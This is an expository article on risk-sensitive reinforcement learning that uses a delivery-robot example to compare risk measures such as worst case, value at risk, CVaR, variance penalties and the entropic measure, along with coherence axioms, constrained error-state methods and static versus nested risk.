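# Risk-sensitive policy optimisation in reinforcement learning: methods, choices and limits under adversarial perturbation

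## What a risk-sensitive policy is and what uncertainty it faces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In the standard form, the agent looks for the behaviour with the best average result. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes this goal, usually so that rare bad results count for more. The idea goes back at least to 1972, when Howard and Matheson applied exponential utility, a way of weighting outcomes borrowed from economics, to sequential decisions. Interest in it comes from fields where one failure does far more harm than one success does good. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, name healthcare, finance, robotics and autonomous driving, and argue that training on the average alone leaves policies in these fields exposed to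 rare catastrophes.

### Decisions, returns and the ordinary learner

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r for each step, and the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, a),

the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A run of the policy produces a string of rewards, and their sum is the return:

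G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reserves "return" for the average of the discounted sum of rewards, while *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) uses it for the sum itself, which differs from one run to the next. The second usage is more convenient for discussing risk, since risk lies in those differences.

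Two averages do most of the work in ordinary reinforcement learning. The value function is the average return from a given state under a given policy:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π].

The Q-value also fixes the first action:

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π].

An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would need nothing else. It would take the action with the highest one.

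Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those numbers from experience. After each step the agent computes a temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The first two terms are what the step turned out to be worth: the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best continuation. The last term is what the agent had estimated beforehand. It then moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the new figure:

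Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ.

In a finite MDP, the estimates converge to the true Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and η shrinks at a suitable rate. The update uses the same formula whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, so for a given η, equally large surprises change the estimate by the same amount.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by two routes. The safe route always gives a return of 8. The fast route crosses a busy loading yard. With probability 0.95 the robot gets through and the return is 10, and with probability 0.05 it crashes and the return is −20. Each delivery is a single decision, so there is no discounting. The fast route's expected return is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, which is higher than the safe route's 8.

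Q-learning learns this without being given the probabilities. When its estimate for the fast route is 8.5, a clean run produces an error of +1.5 and a crash an error of −28.5. Because 95% of runs are clean, these errors cancel on average (0.95 × 1.5 = 0.05 × 28.5), so the estimate settles at 8.5 and the agent takes the fast route.

It may look cautious for a while on the way there. With η fixed at 0.1, one crash lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 5.65, below the safe route's 8, and it takes eight runs without a crash to bring the estimate back above 8. The detours in between come from noise in the estimate rather than risk aversion, and they die out as η shrinks.

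García and Fernández call this way of choosing risk-neutral because it ignores the variance of the outcomes and every other aspect of their spread. It can be reasonable. Compared with the safe route, a clean fast run gains 2 points and a crash loses 28, so fourteen clean runs offset one crash, and the robot averages nineteen clean runs per crash. A company that has a large fleet and cares only about its yearly total should therefore send its robots through the yard. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that fluctuations between runs average out when a policy runs many times.

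It can take many deliveries for the advantage of fast delivery to show, though. The reward from a single fast delivery has a standard deviation of about 6.5, against an advantage of 0.5, so it takes 171 deliveries before that advantage equals one standard deviation of the average reward. A good long-run average may not reassure the owner of a single robot, or people in a yard where a reward of −20 stands for an injured worker. Rigter similarly remarks that passengers and regulators will hardly be reassured to hear that a self-driving car *typically* avoids crashes.

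None of this is visible in the Q-value, which would be the same for a third route that returned 8.5 every time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that two actions can have the same expected return but very different risk profiles. García and Fernández reproduce a starker case, which Heger devised in 1994. Leaving aside a small term common to both, one policy averages 311 and the other 310, but the worst outcome is 44 under the first and 310 under the second. The first policy is better by the risk-neutral criterion because its average is one point higher, even though its worst case is 266 points lower.

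To treat such policies differently, an agent needs to know more than their average return. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) proposed learning the whole distribution of returns. They considered this fundamental to reinforcement learning in general, whereas earlier work had used the distribution only for particular purposes such as risk-aware behaviour. Other quantities can also be calculated from the distribution; *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) mentions the variance and the probability that the return falls below some threshold. For example, the probability of a negative return is 5 per cent on the robot's fast route and zero on the safe one.

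A risk-sensitive policy maximises a risk measure instead of the average return. A risk measure is a rule that turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. Farhi notes that some risk measures favour conservative policies by penalising bad outcomes, while others favour opportunistic ones by giving extra weight to rare good outcomes. Most of the interest, and all of the safety interest, is in the conservative kind.

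### Why not simply raise the penalty?

The robot example doesn't require a risk-sensitive method. If −20 is too small a penalty for a crash, the designer can increase it and keep maximising the average. Any crash penalty beyond −30 pulls the fast route's average below 8, and ordinary Q-learning then takes the safe route.

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave function of the outcome, one that flattens out as the outcome improves, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. To make an agent risk-averse by changing its reward, a designer would therefore want a new reward whose return is a concave function of the old return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that this does not work in general. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in the same order and γ is at least 0.5,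 the return under one must equal the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the relationship cannot be curved. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action does not include that information.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem has limits, because it covers all conceivable trajectories, including those that a given environment rules out. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a designer can build any curve into the reward. The robot's single choice is the simplest such tree. But the designer must know the environment in detail, and the reward won't have the same effect in a different one. In a weaker sense, a reward is always enough, because for any fixed policy that maps each state to one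 action, some reward makes that policy optimal. However, the designer must already know the right policy to find that reward. Raising the penalty is therefore a reasonable fix for a small problem that someone understands completely (the −30 above came from knowing the 5 per cent), but it is guesswork for anything larger.

### Chance, ignorance and opponents

The robot example has so far assumed that the crash probability is known. In practice, a delivery can fail because of bad luck, because the 5 per cent estimate was wrong, or because someone deliberately interfered. A policy that copes with one of these will not necessarily cope with the others.

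Bad luck, or aleatoric uncertainty, is chance within a known model. The robot's designer may know that one run in twenty ends in a crash and still be unable to predict whether the next one will. Rigter gives a medical example. An aggressive treatment may have the best outcome for most patients but seriously harm a minority, and because patients vary, nobody can predict the exact result for any one of them. A doctor might reasonably prefer a milder treatment that works slightly less well for the majority.

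Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the model, which here means uncertainty about whether the crash probability is really 5 per cent. The two routes have the same average at a crash probability of one in fifteen, about 6.7 per cent. Suppose the estimate comes from 100 trial runs with five crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from roughly 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, which is too wide to show which route has the better average. With 10,000 runs and 500 crashes, the interval shrinks to about half a point either side of 5 per cent, which is narrow enough to show it, but one delivery in twenty still ends in a crash. Rigter uses this difference to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, since more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

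They also behave differently over time. If the crash probability is either 0 or 10 per cent, and the designer thinks each equally likely, then a single delivery is the same gamble as one with a known crash probability of 5 per cent. But over several thousand deliveries, the known 5 per cent gives an average return close to 8.5, whereas the uncertain probability gives one close to either 10 or 7, because an error in the probability affects every run and doesn't average out.

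Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference as a matter of where to apply the curve. Let b(m) be the designer's degree of belief in model m, and U a concave function. A policy averse to chance maximises

Σ b(m) · E[U(G) | m],

and a policy averse to ignorance maximises

Σ b(m) · U(E[G | m]),

where both sums run over the candidate models. In the first formula U acts on the individual returns, 10 and −20, so the known 5 per cent and the even bet between 0 and 10 per cent get the same score. In the second it acts on the average under each model. The even bet now enters as 10 and 7, and U marks it down for the spread; the known 5 per cent enters as a plain 8.5, crashes and all.

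Eriksson and Dimitrakakis think the second formula matters more, because a learning agent starts without knowing its environment and because systems such as autonomous vehicles are nearly deterministic. The claim about determinism is more convincing for the vehicle than for the traffic around it. They also point out that the best-known early algorithm in the field, which Mihatsch and Neuneier published in 2002, deals only with chance.

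A designer can also handle ignorance without degrees of belief. In the robust approach, as Rigter describes it, the designer lists the plausible models and chooses the policy whose worst average across them is best. If the crash probability could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent, the fast route's worst average is 7, so the designer chooses the safe route. Rigter objects that this approach can sacrifice performance in nearly every case to guard against one very unlikely case, and that it ignores chance because it considers only the average within each model.

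The last possibility is an opponent who chooses the disturbance. Someone who wants the robot to crash might push a pallet into its path as it turns into the yard, or tamper with its camera so that a blocked lane looks clear. The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) sorts disturbances by whether they enter through the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. Blocking just one fast run in fifty raises the crash probability to 6.9 per cent and lowers the average to 7.93, slightly below that of the safe route. An opponent can also study the policy first and attack where it is weakest. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warned that policies able to withstand random deviations, such as sensor noise, could still fail on deviations that an algorithm had crafted against them.

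Mathematically, ignorance of a probability can be treated much like an opponent. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) treats an MDP with imprecisely known probabilities as a game in which one player picks the action and the other picks the disturbance. The second player may choose a new disturbance at every step, whereas an unknown crash rate is one fixed number. Modelling the rate as fixed is more accurate but makes the problem drastically harder to solve, so an opponent often serves as a pessimistic model of ignorance. Engineers also train controllers against an opponent. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a second learner tries to destabilise the aircraft. Its reward is the negative of the controller's, and the two take turns to train.

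Autonomous driving research already has different tools for handling ignorance, chance and adversaries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one method that estimates uncertainty due to ignorance from an ensemble of networks, and uncertainty due to chance from the learned quantiles of the return. It also describes separate work that trains the car alongside an adversary.

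### From a measure to a tested policy

Building a risk-sensitive policy takes five steps. First, the designer chooses a risk measure, which fixes how heavily a crash weighs against a quick delivery. Second, the designer decides whether to apply the measure once to the return of a whole run or at every step, a choice that can change the resulting policy. Third, the agent trains on that objective, which is hard because the outcomes that matter most are the ones it sees least often. Fourth, the designer works out which errors in the model the policy withstands, for example by checking whether it would still be a good choice if the crash rate were 8 or 15 per cent. Finally, the designer tests the finished policy against an attacker who knows it and chooses the disturbance based on it.

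## Choosing a risk measure and seeing which policy it picks

ρ(G) is the number that a risk measure gives to the return G. The measures of the return compared below all value the delivery robot's safe route at 8, so the robot's choice depends on whether the fast route (10 with probability 0.95, −20 with probability 0.05) scores above or below 8. Many of the original papers come from finance or control theory and use losses or costs, where lower is better, so the formulas here have the opposite sign from theirs.

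### From the worst outcome to the worst tenth

The most cautious measure is the worst case,

ρ(G) = min G,

the lowest return that can happen at all. It values the fast route at −20, so the robot takes the safe one. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterpart of Q-learning for this criterion and named it Q̂-learning. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes the update as

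Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) }.

Estimates can only fall under this rule, so they must all start too high. On the fast route, the first clean run lowers the estimate to 10 and the first crash lowers it to −20, where it stays. Until that first crash, the worst-case learner favours risk more than the ordinary one does, because it values the fast route at 10. There is a 36 per cent chance that its first twenty runs on that route include no crash.

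The worst case needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them. But it ignores them even when they are known, so the fast route would score −20 even if the robot crashed once in a billion runs. Majumdar and Pavone observe in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Mihatsch and Neuneier called the criterion "typically too restrictive" in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002). It also cannot rank policies that share the same worst outcome, as all policies did in a small grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki used in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005).

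One repair is to disregard outcomes that are rare enough. Heger proposed a criterion of this kind too, which Geibel and Wysotzki describe as worst-case control that neglects bad outcomes with a probability below some level α. Finance has a close relative, value at risk:

VaR_α(G) = the largest x for which P(G < x) ≤ α.

The return falls below VaR with a probability of at most α. For the fast route, VaR is −20 when α is less than 0.05 and 10 when α is 0.05 or more. At α = 0.1 the robot therefore takes the fast route, and values it more highly than a risk-neutral robot would (10 against 8.5). It would make the same choice if a crash gave a return of −20,000 instead of −20. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with costs. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, and another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in both cases. Minimising VaR at α = 0.3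 selects the second controller, because its middle cost is 0.01 lower.

Value at risk does have a statistical advantage. Föllmer and Weber (2015) point out in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that quantiles are robust in the classical sense, meaning that a few outliers barely change them. This robustness helps little where the quantile jumps, as in the robot example, where at α = 0.05 a change in the crash rate from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent moves value at risk from 10 to −20.

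Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over the bad tail instead of reading off its edge:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du.

This is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. An equivalent formula is often easier to use:

CVaR_α(G) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)] }.

Here z is a trial cut-off, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For the fast route and any α of at least 0.05, the best cut-off is z = 10. A crash falls short of it by 30 and happens 5 per cent of the time, so the average shortfall is 1.5 and

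CVaR_α = 10 − 1.5/α.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, 8.5. It falls to 8 at α = 0.75, and for any smaller α the robot takes the safe route. At α = 0.1 the fast route is worth −5, since crashes make up half of the worst tenth of runs. At α = 0.05 and below, it is worth −20.

So CVaR depends on how bad a crash is, unlike value at risk, and on how likely a crash is, unlike the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

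CVaR's weakness is that it ignores outcomes outside the tail. At α = 0.05, the fast route would still have a CVaR of −20 even if a clean run returned 1,000. Whether a given α is moderate or extreme therefore depends on the failure rate, which the designer may not know. Data are also scarce in the tail. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.01, the estimate uses only the ten worst.

### Penalising the spread

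Another approach keeps the average and subtracts something for the spread around it. The simplest version is

ρ(G) = E[G] − c · Var(G),

where c is at least 0. Geibel and Wysotzki trace the idea to portfolio theory and Markowitz's work of the 1950s. It needs only two statistics, and the trade-off between them is easy to explain. The fast route's variance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 30² = 42.75, so its score is 8.5 − 42.75c, and the robot switches to the safe route when c exceeds about 0.012.

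A variance penalty lowers the score for returns above the mean as well as below it. Suppose an agent can take a certain return of 0 or a gamble that gives 0 or 10 at even odds. The gamble is never worse and is better half the time. But its mean is 5 and its variance 25, so with c = 0.25 it scores 5 − 6.25 = −1.25, and the agent takes the certain 0. The penalty can also make the robot choose a certain crash, which has no variance and scores −20. When c is above two-thirds, the fast route scores less than −20, so the robot prefers the certain crash even though the fast route has only a one-in-twenty chance of crashing.

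A small c doesn't make the measure safe in general, because what counts as small depends on the size of the rewards. Majumdar and Pavone get the same kind of reversal with ordinary numbers. Under four equally likely disturbances, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher, but with c = 1 it scores worse (3.75 against 3.4375, where lower is better) because its single cost of 1 adds to the variance.

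Exponential utility avoids this. It passes the return through a curve before averaging, and the curve always rises, so a better outcome can never lower the score. For a risk-averse agent the utility is −exp(βG) with β negative. Utilities are hard to interpret by themselves, so it is usual to convert the average utility back into the certain return that would have the same utility. The result is the entropic risk measure:

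ρ_β(G) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, called this certain return the certain equivalent and showed how to maximise it in an MDP, over both a fixed number of steps and an unlimited run. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the average return, and as β goes to minus infinity, it approaches the worst-case return. The fast route's certain equivalent is 8.27 at β = −0.01, 3.30 at β = −0.1 and −17.0 at β = −1. The robot switches routes at β = −0.0195.

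One reason to choose the exponential over other curves that bend the right way is computational. The exponential of a sum is a product, so without discounting an agent can work backwards through a run one step at a time, multiplying where the ordinary method adds. The other reason concerns behaviour. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues note in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that exponential utility is the only risk-sensitive utility under which an agent's willingness to gamble doesn't depend on what it has already earned. Föllmer and Weber cite a stronger result, which goes back to de Finetti in 1931. If a designer wants a certain equivalent based on some increasing utility, and wants a guaranteed bonus of 5 to raise the value of any gamble by exactly 5, the only choices are the entropic measure and the plain average.

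Discounting removes some of this convenience, because the best action in a state can then depend on how many steps have passed. The measure also fails for losses with heavy tails. If the probability of large losses falls too slowly, the expectation of the exponential is infinite, and every such gamble is worth minus infinity regardless of β. Bounded rewards prevent this, but a single extreme outcome can still dominate the value.

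### Why the entropic measure depends on the units

The entropic measure and the variance penalty are closely related. Write m for the mean return and expand the exponential for small β:

E[exp(βG)] = 1 + βm + (β²/2) E[G²] + …

Then take the logarithm, using log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …:

log E[exp(βG)] = βm + (β²/2)(E[G²] − m²) + …

The bracket is the variance. Dividing by β gives

ρ_β(G) = m + (β/2) Var(G) + (β²/6) E[(G − m)³] + …

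With β negative, the first two terms are the mean minus c times the variance, where c = |β|/2. If the return is normally distributed, the later terms are all zero and the two measures agree exactly, but otherwise they can differ considerably. Under the mean-variance measure, the robot switches routes at c = 0.0117, which corresponds to β = −0.0234. Under the entropic measure, it has already switched at β = −0.0195. Most of this difference comes from the third term, which lowers the fast route's value further because its returns can fall much further below the mean than they can rise above it. In the gamble between 0 and 10, the later terms keep the value from falling below the worst outcome. At β = −0.5, which matches c = 0.25, the gamble is worth 1.37 instead of −1.25.

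The expansion also shows how sensitive the measure is to the reward scale. If every reward is k times as large, the mean grows by a factor of k and the variance by k². The exact relationship is

ρ_β(kG) = k · ρ_{kβ}(G),

so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying β by ten. At β = −0.01 the robot takes the fast route, since 8.27 is more than 8. Now suppose that an engineer records rewards in units one-tenth the size, so that the returns become 100, −200 and 80, and leaves β alone. The fast route is worth 33 and the safe one 80, and the robot changes route although nothing in the yard has changed. Engineers often rescale rewards to make training more stable, so this can easily happen by accident. The variance penalty has the same problem. CVaR doesn't, because α is a probability and has no units.

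### The coherence axioms

Several of these faults are violations of general rules that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed for finance. They called a measure coherent if it meets four axioms. For returns, where higher is better, the axioms are:

- **Monotonicity:** if G is at least as high as H in every outcome, then ρ(G) ≥ ρ(H).
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(G + a) = ρ(G) + a for any constant a.
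- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(kG) = kρ(G) for any k ≥ 0.
- **Superadditivity:** ρ(G + H) ≥ ρ(G) + ρ(H). (With losses the inequality turns round and the name is subadditivity.)

Majumdar and Pavone explain what the axioms mean for robots by imagining a certification agency that requires owners to deposit enough money to cover a robot's possible costs. A robot that never costs more than another should not need a larger deposit. Adding a fixed fee should raise the deposit by that amount. Changing the currency should change the deposit only by the exchange rate. Two robots together should not need more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.

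| Measure | Value of the fast route | Robot takes the safe route when | Monotone | Translation | Homogeneous | Superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.5 | never | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | −20 | always | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Value at risk | −20 if α < 0.05, otherwise 10 | α < 0.05 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | 10 − 1.5/α if α ≥ 0.05, otherwise −20 | α < 0.75 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
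| Mean minus c × variance | 8.5 − 42.75c | c > 0.0117 | no | yes | no | no |
| Entropic | (1/β) log(0.95e^(10β) + 0.05e^(−20β)) | β < −0.0195 | yes | yes | no | no |

Majumdar and Pavone's table differs in one place, where it marks the variance penalty as not translation invariant. That looks like a mistake, because adding a constant to every return raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

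Value at risk fails the last axiom. Suppose two robots each take the fast route and their crashes are independent. At α = 0.06, each robot alone has a value at risk of 10. The chance that at least one crashes is 9.75 per cent, which is above α, so the pair has a value at risk of −10 rather than 20, the sum of their separate values. An owner using this measure would approve each robot separately but reject the pair.

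The entropic measure fails when the robots crash together, for instance because they share a faulty map. At β = −0.1, each robot is worth 3.30 alone, but the pair is worth −10.5. The two robots' returns are always equal, so the pair's return is twice that of one robot, and the same example shows that the measure violates homogeneity.

Whether the entropic measure's dependence on scale is a defect depends on what the rewards represent. Föllmer and Weber think the homogeneity axiom is questionable in finance, because it implies that an acceptable position remains acceptable at any size. They prefer the wider class of convex measures, which includes the entropic measure. This class drops homogeneity but still requires that mixing two positions doesn't increase risk. Their argument carries over to robots if the rewards stand for something real. An accident that injures ten people may well be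 more than ten times as bad as one that injures a single person, and a measure may reasonably reflect that. If the rewards are arbitrary points chosen to make training work, the dependence on scale has no such justification and can mislead.

When outcomes are independent, the entropic value of a total is exactly the sum of the separate values, as Föllmer and Weber note, so pooling a fleet's deliveries doesn't reduce the risk penalty per delivery. Over 10,000 independent deliveries, the safe route gives a total of 80,000. The fast route gives 85,000 on average with a standard deviation of about 650, so it is almost certain to come out ahead. But at β = −0.1 the entropic value of the fast total is only 33,000, so the company sends every robot by the safe route. Under CVaR at α = 0.1, the safe route is better for a single delivery, but the fast total is valued at roughly 83,800, so the fast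 route is better for all 10,000. For a company that cares about its yearly total, CVaR gives the more sensible answer.

The plain average and the worst case are both coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine which measure to choose. Every coherent measure equals the lowest average over some set of reweighted outcome distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was originally. At α = 0.75, that allows a crash rate of up to one in fifteen, the rate at which the two routes have the same average.

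Majumdar and Pavone recommend two further axioms for robots. One requires risks with the same distribution to have the same value, and the other gives no credit for pooling risks that rise and fall together. Only CVaR and weighted mixtures of CVaR at different levels satisfy all six axioms. CVaR ignores good outcomes, but a mixture can take them into account, for example by combining CVaR at α = 0.1 with the plain average. The weights need care, because putting 4 per cent on CVaR is enough to send the robot the safe way. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that the pooling axioms suit low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot do those two things separately, so it is unclear what pooling them would mean.

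### When the danger is missing from the return

All these measures work on the return, and none of them can respond to a harm that the return leaves out. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore define risk without it. The designer marks some states as error states, and the risk of a policy π from state s is the probability of ever entering one:

risk(s) = P(the run enters an error state | start in s, follow π).

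The agent then maximises its average return subject to risk(s) ≤ ω, where the designer sets the limit ω. Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode. The return is the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when lives are at stake. A large negative reward for explosions would make them rarer, but the designer would not know how likely they still were.

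To learn such a policy, the agent keeps a second set of Q-values for a signal that is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected sum of that signal is the probability of an error. The agent maximises

ξ · (average return) − risk,

starting at ξ = 0, where only safety counts, and raising ξ in small steps until the risk passes ω. For the delivery robot, the crash is the error state. The fast route has a risk of 0.05, so it is allowed when ω is 0.05 or more. The weighted score favours it once ξ exceeds 0.1, which is equivalent to an extra crash penalty of 1/ξ = 10 on top of the existing 20. This is the same −30 that the designer had to work out by hand when adjusting the reward, but here the search finds it from a limit on the crash rate.

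In their grid world, error states lined two edges, and 21 per cent of moves went in a wrong direction. With the risk limit ω set to 0.13, the policy with the highest value exceeded the limit on two ordinary squares. The search stopped at a policy that kept the risk below the limit on every ordinary square.

Geibel and Wysotzki's second experiment gives stronger support for the definition. A controller sets the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. It gets the highest reward by holding the outflow at 0.8, but the inflow is random and the tank's level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The reward depends only on the outflow. A policy that always chooses 0.8 therefore has a return of zero in every run. This is the highest possible return, so the policy has the best possible average and worst case, and no variance. An agent using any of the measures in the table would choose this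 policy, at any risk-averse setting, however often the tank overflowed or ran low. Geibel and Wysotzki confirmed this for Mihatsch and Neuneier's algorithm, whose result hardly changed as they varied its risk parameter, kappa. The reward ought to include the tank level, but making the agent more risk-averse would not show the designer that it was missing.

The error-state approach also has drawbacks. It treats all errors alike, so a scratched bumper counts as much as an injured worker if the designer marks both as error states. Majumdar and Pavone accept limits of this kind for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where the severity varies. The limit may also be impossible to meet. In a harder version of the tank problem, the lowest risk the learner found was 6.2 per cent. Finally, the best policy may have to choose at random. With ω = 0.025, the delivery robot does best by choosing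 each route with equal probability, which gives a crash rate of exactly 2.5 per cent and an average return of 8.25. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable, and so gave up some return.

### What to ask about a stated choice

Suppose a developer reports that a robot uses "a risk-averse objective with CVaR at 0.1". Given the tank example, an evaluator would first ask whether the return includes the harm at issue. The evaluator also needs to know whether the measure applies to the return of a whole run or to each step, because the same α can mean very different things. For an entropic measure or a variance penalty, the evaluator can't interpret β or c without knowing the reward scale, including any rescaling during training.

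The most informative way to compare risk measures may be to find the crash rate below which the robot takes the fast route under each one, because this puts them on the same scale. For a risk-neutral robot, the limit is 6.7 per cent. It is 0.67 per cent with CVaR at α = 0.1 and about 1.2 per cent with the entropic measure at β = −0.1. With value at risk at α = 0.1 it is 10 per cent, so this nominally risk-averse robot takes the fast route at higher crash rates than the risk-neutral one does. In a larger problem nobody can work out these limits by hand, but an evaluator can vary the failure rate in a simulator, retrain, and see where the policy changes.

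An evaluator should also check whether the measure avoids or seeks risk, since there are good reasons to seek it in some settings. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems using the entropic measure with a positive β, which moves the objective from the average reward towards the maximum. They argue that a pretrained model strongly favours certain kinds of solution and that ordinary training mostly reinforces these. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, they started the policy near an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action had a reward of 1.0. The risk-neutral learner stayed at 0.6, and learners with β of 4 or more found the best action.

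Compared with ordinary training, risk-seeking training makes rare successes on hard problems affect the update more and rare failures on easy problems affect it less. Suppose a model tries a problem sixteen times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training gives the correct answer a weight of 0.94, while risk-seeking training with β = 2 gives it 2.14. If the model is instead wrong only once in sixteen tries, the wrong answer's weight changes from −0.94 to −0.43.

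A 7-billion-parameter model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 26.6 to 28.6 per cent with one attempt per problem, and from 45.3 to 48.3 per cent when one success in 32 attempts was enough. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points on the 32-attempt score and nothing on the single-attempt score. The 7-billion model occasionally failed some problems that its ordinarily trained counterpart always solved. A very large β also slowed learning, and Jiang and colleagues settled on β = 2.

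Seeking risk makes sense here because a failed attempt uses only some computing time and an automatic check can discard it. The same holds for a robot practising in a simulator, but not for one in a real loading yard. The uncertainty here also differs in kind because it comes from the model's random choice of answer, not from the world.

Even for language models, papers disagree about whether to seek or avoid risk. *RiskPO* (2025) reports that a risk-averse objective prevents premature overconfidence and extends the range of problems models can solve. Jiang and colleagues attribute much the same benefit to seeking risk. The two findings need not conflict. Seeking risk among the answers to one problem gives hard problems more weight in training. Aversion to risk across a set of problems does the same, because the hard ones make up the bad tail. An evaluator therefore needs to know which distribution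 the measure applies to in order to interpret "averse" or "seeking".

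## Measuring risk over the whole return or step by step

The delivery robot has so far made a single decision per run. When a run contains several decisions, the designer must also choose what the risk measure ρ applies to. Static risk applies it once, to the return of the whole run:

ρ(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …)

Nested risk applies it at every step, to the reward of that step plus the value of what follows:

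ρ(r₀ + ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + …)))

Here each inner ρ depends on the state the agent has reached by then. The two formulas give the same number when ρ is the plain average, but usually not when ρ is CVaR, and the difference can be large.

### How the gap grows with the length of a run

Suppose a run has two independent steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. The total loss is 2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.81. The worst tenth of runs consists of the 1 per cent that lose 2 and another 9 per cent that lose 1, so at α = 0.1 the static CVaR is a loss of

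(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.1.

The nested calculation starts from the last step. The worst tenth of that step's outcomes are exactly the cases with a loss, so its CVaR is 1, whatever happened earlier. The first step adds a loss of 0 or 1 to that value, and its worst tenth is again the cases with a loss. The nested CVaR is therefore 2, the largest possible total loss.

| Steps in the run | Average loss | Static CVaR at 0.1 (as a loss) | Nested CVaR at 0.1 (as a loss) | Nested level that would match the static figure |
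|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.5 | 100 | 0.65 |

When steps are independent, nested CVaR is the sum of the CVaRs of each step. Static CVaR grows more slowly because lucky steps offset unlucky ones within a run. The chance of losing on all 100 steps is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet nested CVaR values the run as if this were certain. The last column shows that the whole-run level matching a per-step level of 0.1 changes with the number of steps.

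The reweighting description of CVaR explains the gap. At α = 0.1, static CVaR lets an imaginary opponent make any complete run up to ten times as likely. Nested CVaR allows a factor of up to ten at every step, and so up to 100 over two steps. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, call the nested version very conservative because the worst can happen at each step.

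Measuring risk step by step instead of over the whole return can reverse a decision. Under static CVaR at α = 0.1, a company planning 10,000 independent deliveries prefers the fast route, as the previous section calculated. Under nested CVaR, each fast delivery is worth −5, so the total is −50,000, compared with 80,000 for the safe route. The company therefore never uses the fast route, however many deliveries it makes.

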